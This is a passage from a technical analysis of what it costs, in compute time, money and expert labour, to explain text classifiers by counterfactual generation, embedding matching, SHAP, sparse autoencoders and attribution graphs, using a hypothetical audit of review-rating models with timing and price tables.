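Gat and colleagues say matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation. The table shows the times they measured, in seconds, for reviews of 50 tokens.

| Method | One review, one stand-in | One review, ten stand-ins | 100 reviews, one stand-in each | 100 reviews, ten stand-ins each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with three examples | 2.52 | 2.98 | 252.3 | 298.3 |
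| ChatGPT with instructions only | 2.45 | 2.95 | 245.3 | 295.3 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.84 | 1.03 | 84 | 102.2 |
| Match by concept labels (Approx) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Match by the causally trained encoder | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The claim holds for 100 reviews, where ChatGPT took 900 to 1,100 times as long as the encoder. For a single review, ChatGPT took about 80 to 100 times as long. Approx is slower than the encoder because it first runs three classifiers to label the other concepts.

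Much of the thousandfold difference comes from how the methods handled the 100 reviews. The encoder processed them together, whereas the generators took exactly 100 times as long as for one review, which suggests they processed them one at a time. An analyst can usually send a commercial service many requests at once. If the analyst sent 50 at a time and the service didn't slow down, ChatGPT would need about 5 seconds for the 100 reviews, or 18 times as long as matching.

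At the measured speeds, generating ten counterfactuals for each of the audit's 8,000 changes would take about six and a half hours with one request at a time, or 8 minutes with 50 at once. Matching would take about 22 seconds. Few auditors would mind waiting 8 minutes, but the difference matters more to a doctor who wants all eight effects for one message during a consultation. Getting them would take 24 seconds with successive requests to ChatGPT and a quarter of a second with matching.

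### What generation costs now

Gat and colleagues also objected to the price of running a large language model for every explanation, and Wu and colleagues had the same reservation about GPT-3. The price of the audit depends on how many tokens it uses. If each call uses 500 input tokens, for the instructions, three examples and the review, and 50 output tokens, the 80,000 calls use 40 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens.

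The table uses standard list prices from September 2026. OpenAI's *Pricing* still included the two model families that Gat and colleagues used, and OpenAI listed the GPT-6 models later that month.

| Generator | Price per million tokens of input | Price per million tokens of output | Cost of 80,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | $30 | $60 | $1,440 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | $26 |
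| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $120 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $6 |

An auditor who can wait for the results pays half as much by submitting the requests as a batch. If people wrote the 80,000 texts instead, they would need almost 2,700 hours, assuming two minutes per text.

Prices are also falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent, three weeks after launch. The cut would have reduced the cost of the audit from about $64 to $13, and the audit would now cost $6 with GPT-6 Luna. But the benchmark results in the previous section come from older generators, so an auditor would have to check how well the cheapest model edits before relying on it.

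The audit would cost $520 instead of $120 if Sol wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each edit, billed at the price of ordinary output. Using 300-word texts, like those in LIBERTy, would raise the cost to nearly $800 even without reasoning, mainly because the examples in the prompt would also be longer.

Predictions from the models being explained can cost more than the counterfactuals. If all five models were commercial and priced like Sol, and each prediction took 150 tokens of input and one of output, the 405,000 predictions would cost about $126. That assumes the service returns the probability of each rating. If it returns only the rating, the auditor has to estimate the probabilities by repeating each request. With 50 repetitions, the number Matton and colleagues used in their tests of self-explanations, the total would be about $6,300.

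The 2023 objection that generation is too expensive no longer holds for an audit of this size, though it still partly applies to a company that wants to explain every prediction. At Sol's prices, the 80 counterfactuals for one review cost 12 cents. That is negligible for a hiring decision, but a website that rates a million reviews a day would pay $120,000 a day, or $6,000 with Luna.

### Hiding words takes more predictions

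SHAP needs no generated texts, but it takes many predictions because it hides words in different combinations. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), computing exact Shapley values takes at least 2^d operations, where d is the number of features. A 50-word review would take about a million billion operations.

In practice, SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these combinations. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the estimates for text classifiers become stable only with more than 2,000 samples per text. At 2,000 samples, the audit would take 10 million predictions, about 25 times as many as generation and more than 1,000 times as many as matching.

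Studies with a narrower aim can use fewer samples. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives influenced five language models' answers to 285 questions. It used 200 samples per question, or 57,000 calls per model, which was enough to detect the adjectives with large effects. Follow-up experiments on prompt wording and on interactions brought the total to about 1,425,000 calls.

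Hiding larger units of text can reduce the number of combinations. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports. These disclosures average 13.5 pages but have only about five headings, so treating each headed part as one feature leaves 2^5 = 32 combinations, few enough to compute exact values. But the result can't show which sentence under a heading mattered.

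Another way is to train a second model to predict the Shapley values directly. Once trained, the one in *Beyond Surface Alignment* needs no further runs of the explained model. But it has to be trained on the explained model's behaviour, so some of the computation is done once for each explained model instead of being repeated for every text.

Randomness in a model's output can increase the number of runs needed to explain it. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which chatbots usually don't do. An analyst who can't switch off the randomness has to average several outputs for every combination of words.

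### Tracing costs computing and expert time

Sparse autoencoders require most of their computing at the start, when they are trained. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than 20 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. Other researchers can now use the collection for free, but only on those models. An auditor who needs features from one layer of one model would need far less computing than DeepMind used.

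People have to interpret the results. When Anthropic introduced its attribution graphs in 2025, it reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per graph, tracing all 1,000 reviews in all five models would take 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. A more realistic sample of 20 reviews per model would still take 300 hours. Language models may do some of this reading, but someone would have to check their interpretations.

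### Costs that cheaper computing does not remove

Both generation and matching depend on a causal graph, which has to be drawn by someone who knows the field. For each pair of concepts, the expert has to decide whether either one influences the other. Four concepts make six pairs, eight make 28, and twenty make 190. The same graph works for every model used on the task, but a graph for restaurant reviews wouldn't work for a hospital's task. A language model could suggest the arrows for a few cents, but the expert would still have to check them.

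Labelling concepts now takes much less human work. The people who labelled CEBaB made about 377,000 judgements, five for each concept and each rating. At the same rate, labelling the concepts in the 1,463 reviews that Gat and colleagues used for training and as candidates would take people about 29,000 judgements, and ChatGPT's labels worked just as well. Restaurant reviews are an easy case, though, because almost anyone can tell whether a diner liked the food. If the concept is a symptom that a patient describes vaguely, a clinician has to check at least a sample of the labels.

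Researchers face a similar choice when selecting training pairs for proxies. Wu and colleagues note that human edits give the best results but may be expensive, and that pairing existing reviews is cheaper if those reviews already have concept labels.

Privacy rules can forbid a hospital to send patients' messages to an outside company, in which case it can't use ChatGPT to generate counterfactuals from them. OpenAI will process text in a particular region for 10 per cent more, which would add $12 to the $120 audit, but the messages would still go to an outside company. With matching, new messages stay in the hospital, but the training texts still have to be sent to ChatGPT if it writes the counterfactuals for the encoder. The hospital could avoid this by training the encoder on existing messages alone, or by running a generator on its own computers. T5 is small enough for that and was about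 three times as fast as ChatGPT in the measurements above, but someone would first have to write example edits to train it on.

Money may not solve the problem of closed weights, because TCAV, LEACE, CausaLM and attribution graphs all need access that most customers of commercial models can't buy. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which offered limited retraining, and no longer admits new users. Even that service wouldn't have been enough for CausaLM, whose extra training task needs the model's internal representation.
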